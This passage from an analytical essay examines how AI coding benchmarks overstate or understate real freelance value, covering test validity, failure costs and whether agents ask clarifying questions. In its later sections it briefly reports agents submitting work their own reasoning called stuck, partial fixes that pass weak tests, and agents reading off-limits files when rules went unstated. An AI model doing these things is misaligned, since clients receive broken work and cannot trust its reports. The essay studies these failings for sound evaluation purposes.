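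A few large jobs can also have a big effect on the total. One of the 1,488 tasks is a $32,000 feature, which accounts for 3.2% of the money, as much as 640 fixes at $50 each. The gap between GPT-5 and o3 on the public coding tasks was less than that, at $26,000. Readers can't tell from the dollar figures alone whether such a gap comes from dozens of small jobs or from two or three large ones.

### Full pay and free retries

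A model that passes a task's tests is credited with the full price, although a real client might pay less. The earnings also leave out the cost of running the model, which a freelancer who paid it would subtract from their income. This matters because scores depend on how much computing the model uses. DX reports that o1's score rose from 9.3% to 16.5% when OpenAI let it reason for longer, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.3-Codex at its "xhigh" reasoning setting.

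Retries can raise a score even more. When o1 had seven attempts at each task and only one had to pass, its score rose from 16.5% to 46.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts had been independent, its score would have risen to about 72%. So o1 must have had little chance of solving many of the tasks, however often it tried.

DX takes the improvement as a hint that models may already have the knowledge to solve many more problems. That may be right, but few clients would accept work on these terms. At a 16.5% success rate per attempt, seven attempts at a job produce, on average, just over one solution that works and nearly six that don't, and somebody has to find out which ones work. A benchmark's tests can do this, but a client rarely has a finished test for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

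### What do the failed jobs cost?

Failed jobs don't reduce a model's earnings in SWE-Lancer. If a model takes on ten jobs at $100 each and gets six right, it earns $600. Assume for simplicity that each correct job is worth exactly $100 to the client, and that the client doesn't pay for the four failures. Those failures may still cost the client money, depending on how the faults are discovered.

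| Cost of each failure | What might have happened | SWE-Lancer earnings | Value of the six good jobs minus the cost of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | The app doesn't start, and the client deletes the change at once | $600 | $600 |
| $100 | An engineer spends an hour finding the fault and undoing the change | $600 | $200 |
| $200 | The fault reaches customers, and staff spend a morning answering complaints | $600 | −$200 |

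The agent does more harm than good if a failure costs more than $150. In general, if a share p of equally priced jobs succeeds, the break-even cost of a failure is p / (1 − p) times the price of a job. On a $100 job, that is about $36 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 26.2% success rate on the public coding tasks and about $438 at GPT-5.3-Codex's 81.4%. The dollar figure understates the improvement in this respect, because earnings on such a set of jobs would have roughly tripled in a year, while the cost of failure that a client could tolerate would have risen about twelvefold.

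This assumes that a typical failure costs the same whichever model produced it, which may be wrong. A weak model often produces something that plainly doesn't work. A stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, so a larger share of them would reach customers. A client can also pay someone to check each job, which is worth doing if the checks cost less than the damage they prevent.

The metric also gives no credit for turning down a job. Suppose two agents are each offered the same ten jobs, which pay $100 each. Both hand in good solutions to six of them, but one agent declines the other four and the other hands in bad solutions. Both earn $600. If each bad solution costs the client $200, the client is $800 better off with the agent that declined. A freelancer who often delivered broken work would also find it harder to get hired again, but in SWE-Lancer a model's failures don't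 affect the next task.

### Would the model have got the job?

The earnings also include pay for jobs that the model might never have won. The management tasks exist only because several freelancers competed for the same job, but in the coding tasks the agent has the job from the start. If the agent had to compete with four equally convincing freelancers for each job, it would win a fifth of the jobs. An agent that could solve 81.4% of the tasks would then be paid for only about 16% of all the tasks.

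An agent could make up for this by applying for many more jobs than a person has time for. But if that paid well, other people would run agents too and compete for the same jobs. The prices in SWE-Lancer are what Expensify had to offer to get people to do the work. If anyone could get a working $1,000 fix from a model for $5, freelancers selling it would soon have to charge much less than $1,000. The $1 million is therefore a better guide to what clients like Expensify might save than to what anyone could earn by running a model. Clients would also have to spend some of those savings on checking the work.

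## Does code that passes its tests do what the client needs?

How much checking a client has to pay for depends on how often the tests pass code that doesn't do what the client needs or fail code that does. The garden shop's tests passed a script that stripped the leading zeros from phone numbers, and failed one that did what the owner wanted but saved the result as an Excel workbook.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

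Let s be the share of a model's work that the client would accept. Let a be the chance that acceptable work passes the tests, and b the chance that unacceptable work passes. The score q that a benchmark reports is then:

q = a·s + b·(1 − s)

The first term is the acceptable work that passes, and the second is the unacceptable work that passes. Suppose a client would accept 30 of a model's 100 jobs (s = 0.3), and the tests pass 90% of acceptable jobs (a = 0.9) and 30% of unacceptable ones (b = 0.3). Then 27 acceptable jobs and 21 unacceptable ones pass, so the model scores 48%. Only 56% of the passing jobs are acceptable, and a client who relied on the tests would pay for the 21 that aren't.

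The next table keeps the same tests and varies the quality of the model.

| Work the client would accept | Reported score | Share of passing work that is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 25% |
| 30% | 48% | 56% |
| 60% | 66% | 82% |
| 90% | 84% | 96% |

The score is too high for weak models and slightly too low for strong ones, and the two errors cancel out at 75%. The score also understates the differences between models, since ten more acceptable jobs in a hundred raise it by only six points. It still ranks the models correctly if a and b are the same for all of them, but they may not be. Bad work from a model trained heavily against tests may pass more often than bad work from other models.

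Nobody can work out a or b from the test results alone. Someone has to look at the work and decide whether it is acceptable.

### What maintainers think of passing code

Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change into the code. Merging is a reasonable stand-in for a client's acceptance, although maintainers read code closely and many clients can't.

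METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a small first attempt at this comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 requests from two large projects. The requests had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions, each to a different request, and judged none ready to merge.

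Four of the 15 solutions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other code quality problems. One didn't do what the request asked. The staff guessed that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original job took. Four solutions are far too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

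METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) fixed both problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 bug reports and requests, with tests, from 12 open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier.

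The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so they are demanding, or at least inconsistent, reviewers. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

These results give a rough estimate of b. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so their adjusted acceptance rate was about 32%. If no acceptable patch failed the tests, as METR assumes, then about 35% of unacceptable patches passed and about 57% of passing patches were acceptable, which is very close to the invented example. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that weak tests let through up to 28.4% of incorrect patches. That figure should be lower than the 35% above, because a correct patch can still be unfit to merge.

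Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers judged people's patches as strictly as the models'. But they may have recognised some patches that their own projects had already merged, and accepted them more readily. If so, a fair baseline would be lower than 68%, the models' adjusted acceptance rates would be higher, and the true gap would be smaller than 24 points. The gap also ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so it is impossible to tell whether this range reflects differences between the projects or between the individual reviewers.

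The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. On many tasks where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 wrote patches whose only fault was poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models.

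On this benchmark, passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was ready to use, but METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of passing review. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the complaints about quality. The models are also more than a year old.

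Developers merge many of the changes that AI agents submit, but a merge can happen without anyone having read the code. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examines changes that agents made to build scripts (the files that assemble a program from its parts). Developers merged 61.4% of 387 pull requests, mostly as soon as the automatic checks had passed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. People left a recorded review on only about 16% of them, although some maintainers may have looked without commenting. Merging unread code is like an Upwork payment that goes through because the client didn't respond within 14 days.

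Rejections in real projects are also hard to interpret. Some maintainers refuse all AI-written code on principle, according to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), and most of the pull requests in that study were closed without comment. METR's blind reviews are therefore more informative than the far larger counts of merges, even though they involved few reviewers.

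How much the gap applies to freelance work depends on the client. METR notes that large, mature projects have stricter standards for documentation and style than much other software. Expensify has a big codebase and many programmers, so it probably shares most of a maintainer's concerns. The garden shop's owner will never open the script and won't mind clumsy variable names, but does need it to work on the real list. If it doesn't, the owner is less likely than a maintainer to notice before paying.

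### Tests that fail good work

METR looked mainly at patches that had passed, while OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined failures. Experienced engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

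The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the programmer has to make a diagram tool show the types of a program's variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the request never mentions that name. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails, for much the same reason that the Excel workbook failed in the garden shop test.

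In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description didn't mention. In one such task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so a model that did exactly what the description asked would fail.

The 59.4% is a share of only the hard tasks that OpenAI picked out, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Guan and colleagues wrongly report it as a share of the whole benchmark. A model that failed those 82 tasks and passed the rest would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9% when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, so differences between the top models may have had little to do with skill.

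GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, but this may have had more to do with memory than with programming skill. One task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the request never clearly asked for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had such a setting, and it added one. A model that remembers the original fix can pass tests that it couldn't pass through programming skill alone.

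This means METR's assumption that acceptable patches never fail the tests needs some correction, though perhaps not much. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. Most of a middling model's failures are real. But as models improve, a growing share of the tasks they still fail have broken tests, so the same benchmark can overstate a weak model's ability and understate a strong model's.

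OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, while a pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the share at 27.4%. This audit looked for tests that wrongly fail work as well as tests that wrongly pass it. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the reviewers' most common choice of main fault was weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. The agent pipeline put that figure at 4.1%. By the time of the audit, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

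### What nobody writes down

An unstated requirement can let unacceptable work pass if the tests ignore it, or make good work fail if they check it and nobody could have guessed it. In OpenAI's second audit, a requirement is fair to test if a programmer could "reasonably" infer it from the request and the surrounding code. By that standard, tests can fairly check that phone numbers keep their zeros, but not how the code handles the shared email addresses, because only the owner knew about the couples.

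Documentation and fit with the existing code are the clearest cases of requirements that tests miss. In METR's first study, three of the four solutions that passed the tests broke formatting or typing rules, as did 73% of the 11 that failed. Documentation was inadequate in 75% of the passing solutions and 89% of the failing ones. A client can't learn whether code meets a requirement from its test results if passing and failing solutions violate that requirement equally often, and they seem to have broken both of these at nearly the same rate. The sample is tiny, but the result is unsurprising because the tests checked neither requirement.

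Maintainability is how easily the next person can change the code. METR shows one of the agent's solutions, a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. One line sets a count to at least one, and the next line checks whether the count is zero, which it never can be. No test of the function's output could detect this useless check, because deleting it wouldn't change the output, but a later programmer might waste some time wondering what it was for.

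Unusual inputs are easier to test, but somebody has to think of them first. The researcher who typed American phone numbers did not, and the weak tests in SWE-bench Pro have similar gaps. A client's real data will contain inputs that neither the client nor the test writer has thought about. For a script that runs once on 2,000 rows, handling those inputs may be most of the difficulty.

A client may also assume that a program will be fast enough. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to speed up slow code. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the intended improvement when the researchers measured them, and 9 made no significant difference or made the code slower. Only about one change in nine included a speed test. For 17 of 28 merged changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown an improvement.

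An end-to-end test can miss a security fault. If the garden shop's job had been a web page that stored each uploaded customer list at an address anyone could guess, a test that uploads a list and examines the result would still pass. The evidence on security is more about trust than about faults. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, respondents were less willing to accept a security-sensitive change without further explanation if it came from an AI than if it came from a person, even when it had passed the automatic checks. They were reluctant in both cases, and the order of the questions may have exaggerated the difference. Their caution doesn't show how often such code is unsafe. The password study is more direct evidence that working code can contain a security fault, but it studied human programmers.

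### Can better tests cover these needs?

Careless tests cause some of these gaps. If leading zeros matter, a fifth test case can check for them. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describe a much more thorough approach in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They had more than 20 open-source maintainers write tasks from their own projects, with criteria for what they would merge. The benchmark has 150 tasks and combines ordinary tests with automatic checks and a language model's judgement.

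Several of the checks would have caught problems described above. The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. This would have exposed the empty tests in many of the merged speed fixes. The program also limits which files the agent may change. A language model adapts the official tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct fix could pass without a function called `get_annotation`. Another language model compares the code's style and readability with written criteria. The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a solution that misses any of them scores zero.

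The task writers also had to test their own grading by trying to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, and by writing a good solution that differed from the official one to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report that bad solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-bench Pro. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which helps to keep them out of training data but makes the 81% figure hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info".

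One task shows how difficult it is to write such criteria fairly. The task is to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings, and to use it wherever the program prints one. Some warnings run over several lines, and for these Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the ordinary printing command for the rest. The output is the same as if it had used the function throughout, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there.

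The maintainer made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero. An experienced programmer might well have foreseen the problem, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and mentioned it in a comment, or not noticed. Anyone building a benchmark that tests unstated requirements has to decide how much foresight to demand, and demanding too much repeats the mistake made in the tests that OpenAI threw out.

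Even so, scores on FrontierCode have risen quickly. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then raised the standard and made the tasks larger, and the same model scored 45.5%. A solution that misses a blocker scores zero, and none can score above 100%, so at least 45.5% of the model's solutions must have cleared every blocker. Models can evidently learn to meet many requirements that ordinary tests leave out, although Cognition says they still struggle with unstated constraints.

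Guan and colleagues' SWE-Cycle benchmark, which has 489 tasks, gives more of the grading to an agent. In its hardest version, the agent being tested starts with only the code and the request. It has to set up the software, write the fix and write tests for it, as a freelancer might. A second agent, SWE-Judge, grades the work by reading the code as well as running it. It can find logical errors that no test triggers, and it can replace poor tests before using them to judge the fix. Agents that did well on the separate steps did much worse when they had to do all of them together.

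Guan and colleagues report that SWE-Judge's grades agree well with those of human graders. But its list of requirements comes from the request and the official fix, so if the original programmer forgot about leading zeros, the list may omit them too.

An agent that seems to have missed a client's hint may instead have left out a requirement it was given in writing. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, had agents build 50 Python projects from scratch, each from a written list of requirements that contained everything they needed. Since every agent designs its program differently, another agent adapted the original tests to each program. A language model then judged each requirement three times, counting it as met only if all three verdicts agreed. The best agents met about half the requirements. They failed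 mainly by leaving requirements out and not checking their own work, and less often by writing incorrect code. Several generations of models have followed, so that figure is out of date, but the method can distinguish agents that can't infer what a client wants from agents that overlook written requirements.

### Judging how the agent got there

A reviewer can also look at how an agent worked, which sometimes reveals what the tests did not check. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,815 recorded runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its program labels each step as exploring the code, changing it, checking the change, or bookkeeping. It merges at least five successful runs of the same task into a branching map of known routes to a solution, then scores other runs by how well they match the map, whether their steps come in a sensible order, and how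 much effort they waste.

Of the 1,136 runs that passed the tests, 122 (10.7%) scored badly enough for Sahoo and colleagues to call them "Lucky Passes". In 42 of these, the agent tried one similar edit after another until something worked. In 41, it made only part of the fix, and the tests didn't cover the rest. Another 19 were short runs in which the agent never checked its work. The rate ranged from 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

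When the price is fixed, a client pays nothing extra for trial and error that ends in a good patch. The 41 incomplete fixes would leave the client with unfinished work, but they make up only 3.6% of the passing runs. METR's maintainers rejected a far larger share of passing patches, so most of the problems they objected to evidently don't show up as a disorderly process.

Scoring the process can also produce the second kind of error. Fifteen of the lucky passes were valid solutions that took an unusual route. The map consists of runs that passed the tests, so if most of those runs skipped the same unstated requirement, skipping it will look normal. The method is probably most useful for deciding which passing jobs a person should look at first, such as those where the agent never ran its code.

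### Which requirements resist testing?

Better grading takes a lot of time. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the set. That may be worth it for a benchmark that companies will run hundreds of times, but no one would spend a week writing tests for a $120 customer-list job. Benchmarks that cover small, varied jobs and spend little time on each will keep missing things that a few days' thought would have caught.

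Models might eventually make this cheaper. OpenAI's agents found most of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro that people found. Designing a good evaluation from scratch seems harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR exercise in which models proposed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Writing test cases for a script is a much smaller job, so this result is only weak evidence that models would do it badly.

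Spending more money won't settle disagreements about what counts as good work. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. Even a detailed rubric of one maintainer's standards can be a poor guide to another's. Documentation has the same problem, because a program can check that instructions exist but not whether the shop's Saturday assistant could follow them. Disagreements about visual taste are at least as hard to settle.

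Security is also difficult to test, because an attacker can try attacks that the tests don't include. Rubrics can still rule out well-known mistakes, such as storing passwords unprotected, and this would have caught many of the faults in the password study. But passing such a rubric shows only that the code avoids the listed mistakes. For maintainability, the evidence doesn't exist yet, because whether a design is good depends on what the client asks for later. The maintainer who insisted on `LOG_WARNING` was guessing about those future requests.

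Some clients also want a person who can answer for the work. The garden shop's owner, for example, needs someone to call when the delivery list goes wrong on a Saturday morning, and no property of the code can meet that need. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about how they decide whether to approve AI-written changes. Respondents cared more about independent reasoning than about tests, and they valued a clear statement of who was responsible for the code. These are stated preferences, and respondents may be less strict when they are busy.

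Couples who share an email address are perhaps the hardest case for a better test. Once the owner has mentioned them, it is easy to write a test that checks that two people with the same address get two rows. Until then, a programmer can't tell from the posting or the file whether two names at one address are a married couple or one customer entered twice, and can only find out by asking.

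## Do models notice an unclear request and ask about it?

A programmer has to notice that the request is unclear before asking about the couples. A script that merges each couple into one customer runs without an error, so nothing prompts an agent to stop and ask the owner. Researchers test when agents do ask by hiding part of a request and adding a simulated client, a language model that answers the agent's questions.

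### Ambiguity, missing information and conflict

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of an ambiguous request, for a program that reads two numbers, A and B, and outputs "the square of A + B". If A is 2 and B is 3, a programmer who adds before squaring gets 25, while one who squares only A gets 7.

An underspecified request leaves out information that the programmer needs. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describe a task that calls for a warning whenever someone uses an outdated part of a program. The request doesn't specify the form of the warning or the version number it should include.

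In a conflict, the client's demands cannot all be met. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a study of the instruction files that software projects give coding agents, includes a real example. One line of a file gives `packages/ui/components` as the folder for components, and a later line gives `packages/components`. The agent can follow either line, but only the project's owners know which one is out of date.

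### Why a hidden test needs one reading

A test case needs an expected output, so somebody has to choose between 25 and 7 before the benchmark can run. Most researchers then write the choice into the request. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) notes that widely used code benchmarks have concise, well-defined requirements, so their scores don't measure how models handle ambiguous requests. UpBench avoids the problem by leaving out jobs that need follow-up questions.

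If the researcher leaves the request ambiguous and keeps the test, a program that prints 7 fails even though it follows a reasonable reading of the request. A test that accepted both 7 and 25 would avoid this, but it would also pass a program that gave the client the wrong answer. A model that guesses 25 by luck also gets the same score as one that would have asked.

Even a demonstration on a real job can go wrong in this way if the client takes no part in it. Futurism's *Blame Devin* reports that Cognition released a video called "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle" in March 2024 and claimed that its agent Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" on Upwork. Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, disputed this the following month. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, his main complaints were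 that Devin did not complete the advertised task and that it generated errors in its own code. By Brown's account, the client had asked for instructions on setting up some existing software, but Devin wrote code. Tests could have shown whether that code worked, but not whether the client wanted code.

One video is weak evidence about how often Devin misread a request. In a later month-long trial, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, an independent team gave it 20 tasks and counted 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results. TweakTown's 85% seems to count the inconclusive results as failures. The product has changed a lot since then.

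### Taking the details out of a clear task

The usual experiment starts with a clear task that already has tests. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) did this with 164 short programming exercises, and *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did it with the 500 requests in SWE-bench Verified. For *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o shortened each request, keeping the general problem recognisable but removing the details needed to solve it. Agents then worked under three conditions: with the full request, with the short one and no questions, and with the short one and a simulated client who had read the full version and could answer questions. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much worse agents do without the missing details, and the third shows how much of that loss they can recover by asking questions.

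After asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full requests, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. Both models are now old, and the experiment's instructions required them to ask. The next table has more recent results. Its first two rows come from SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues' benchmark of large Upwork jobs. The last two come from the programming half of HiL-Bench (the other half is database queries).

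| Benchmark | Model | Vague request, no questions | Vague request, questions allowed | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Clar | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| SWE-Clar | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| HiL-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| HiL-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 5.3% | 84.7% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss on SWE-Clar but very little on HiL-Bench. One reason is that Trinh and colleagues planted three to five gaps in each HiL-Bench task, all of them essential and impossible to fill by guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 34.6% of the gaps in the programming tasks. If it had a 34.6% chance of asking about each gap, independently of the others, it would ask about every gap in a four-gap task only about 1.4% of the time. HiL-Bench counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which raises the chance of solving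 it a little.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the results table on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, which combines programming and database tasks, listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. Cognition's SWE-2, running in Devin, scored 61.5%. The best scores are close to what the spring models achieved with full information.

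Some of this rise may not be real. The table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3%, but the text on the same page still lists it at 24%, with no explanation. The testing procedure may have changed. Scale Labs has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, and developers can train models for this skill. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for each question about a real gap in the request and penalised it slightly for every other question. The model got better at asking questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on programming tasks.

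The three-attempt rule also inflates the top scores. A model that found each of a task's four gaps 80% of the time, and never made a programming mistake, would give a client who hired it once a correct solution only about 41% of the time. With three attempts, it would solve about 80% of the tasks at least once.

On SWE-Clar, where each model delivers its work once, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of nine models at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%.

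### Noticing the gap

A model may not notice that a request is unclear, may ask a poor question, or may get a good answer and not use it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested noticing separately by giving agents either the full or the shortened request and checking whether they asked anything. When the instructions simply allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the shortened requests. When the instructions said that success depended on asking, it asked nothing about 18% of them, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full requests. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full requests. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The wording of the instructions can evidently matter as much as the model. Both SWE-Clar and HiL-Bench tell the agent to ask, so their scores are a better guide to agents told to ask than to agents working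 with their ordinary settings.

In some recent tests, agents still seldom ask about unclear requests. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions, and removed or blurred the goal, the context or the rules. It tested five models in four scaffolds over 20,160 runs. When the request was unclear, agents asked a question in about 10% of runs in three of the scaffolds and 26.6% in the fourth. How often they asked depended more on the scaffold than on the model.

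| What the request lacked | Runs that finished the task | Runs that finished it and kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal was ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| The goal was missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| The rules were ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| The rules were missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Missing information did more harm than ambiguity here, perhaps because one of the possible readings of an ambiguous request is the right one. The last row, where the request left out rules, is the most relevant to freelance work. The agents finished as many tasks as they did with the full request, but every finished task broke one of the missing rules, for example by reading a file that was off limits. The 0% success rate is partly a result of how Huang and colleagues built the tests, since the agents had no reason to suspect that these rules existed. But the agents also rarely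 asked questions in these cases. Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues used each agent's results on the full request to estimate how much answers would have helped. They estimated that answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% where the rules were missing.

So agents seem more likely to ask when they can't continue than when they can continue but shouldn't. The gap involving the couples is of the second kind. HiL-Bench shows a similar pattern. Each of the four models in the original study found fewer than 40% of the gaps in programming tasks, while the best found 61% in database tasks. Trinh and colleagues think that models have learned enough about ordinary programming practice to always have a plausible guess. It is harder to guess which schools a database query should count as "overcrowded"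 when the request doesn't define the word.

Models that notice a problem don't always ask about it. Trinh and colleagues sorted thousands of failed runs by cause. In 45% of the failures they classed as problems of alignment with the request, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Conflicts should be the easiest gaps to notice, because both demands are often written down. They become harder when the client is one of the two sides. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction. OpenAI's Codex did so in all six of its replies, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all six in one scaffold and three of six in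 another. Because each result is based on only six replies, only the extreme results are informative.

### Asking a useful question

Fang and colleagues deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and wrote a question that would recover each deleted detail. Recovering the details took an average of about 1.6 questions per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.3 questions per problem, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, but many of Gemini's questions missed the deleted details. Letting a model reason for longer improved its code on complete problems but barely improved its questions.

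How often models asked also depended on the kind of detail that was missing. Three of the five models that Fang and colleagues tested without extended reasoning asked about every missing rule on decimal places, and about two thirds of missing units. None asked about more than 17% of the gaps concerning what belongs in a collection, such as which items count as "active". Units and decimals are standard things to check, while the second kind of gap, such as whether two people with one address are one customer, requires some thought about what the client is trying to do. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have improved.

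A good question is also one the client can answer and the agent can't answer alone. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code before asking, and learned almost as much from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek-V2 asked detailed questions about the program's internals, which a person reporting a bug often can't answer. The garden shop's owner could tell the agent what a phone number looks like, but not how the script should store it.

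Even current models stop asking questions too soon. On SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues let agents ask a simulated client as many questions as they wanted. By the time the agents stopped asking, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the rest from the files they had.

Asking appears to work best after reading the material and before writing any code. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in HiL-Bench's database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the request. But when Li and colleagues let two of the cheaper models keep asking questions while they coded, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up their old assumptions with the client's later answers. Stronger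 models might do better.

### Using the answer

To measure agents' understanding of the request separately from their programming, Li and colleagues copied each agent's conversation with the client into two runs. In one run, the agent built the software. In the other, it answered about five questions per job on what the client wanted, and a language model graded the answers.

When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly in only 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in another 2% to 15%. But for 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent gave a correct description and its software still failed the matching test. In one job, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error if it received badly formed data. But its code first converted whatever it received into a list, which turned one kind of bad data into a valid empty list, so the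 program reported no error.

These small losses add up because a job passes only if it meets every requirement. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements but passed 67% of the jobs. In the first table, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49 of the 100 jobs after asking questions and 26 more with a complete specification, so roughly half of its failures came from information that it didn't get or misunderstood. It failed the other 25 jobs even with the complete specification.

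### When is a question worth asking?

Every question takes some of the client's time and may delay the work. Let c be the cost of this in dollars, p the chance that the programmer's best guess is wrong, and L the loss if it is. Asking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, assuming the client knows the answer. Suppose a question costs the garden shop's owner and the freelancer a total of $5.

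| Unclear point | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two people with one email address one customer? | 40% | $60 | $24 |
| Should the cleaned list be a CSV or an Excel file? | 50% | $2 | $1 |
| Does the owner need the deleted rows for the tax accounts? | 5% | $400 | $20 |

The freelancer should ask about the couples and the tax accounts but pick a file format without asking, even though that guess is the most likely of the three to be wrong. Making the choice easy to undo is often simpler than asking. For example, the script could keep the deleted rows in a second file and mark possible couples for the owner to check instead of merging them.

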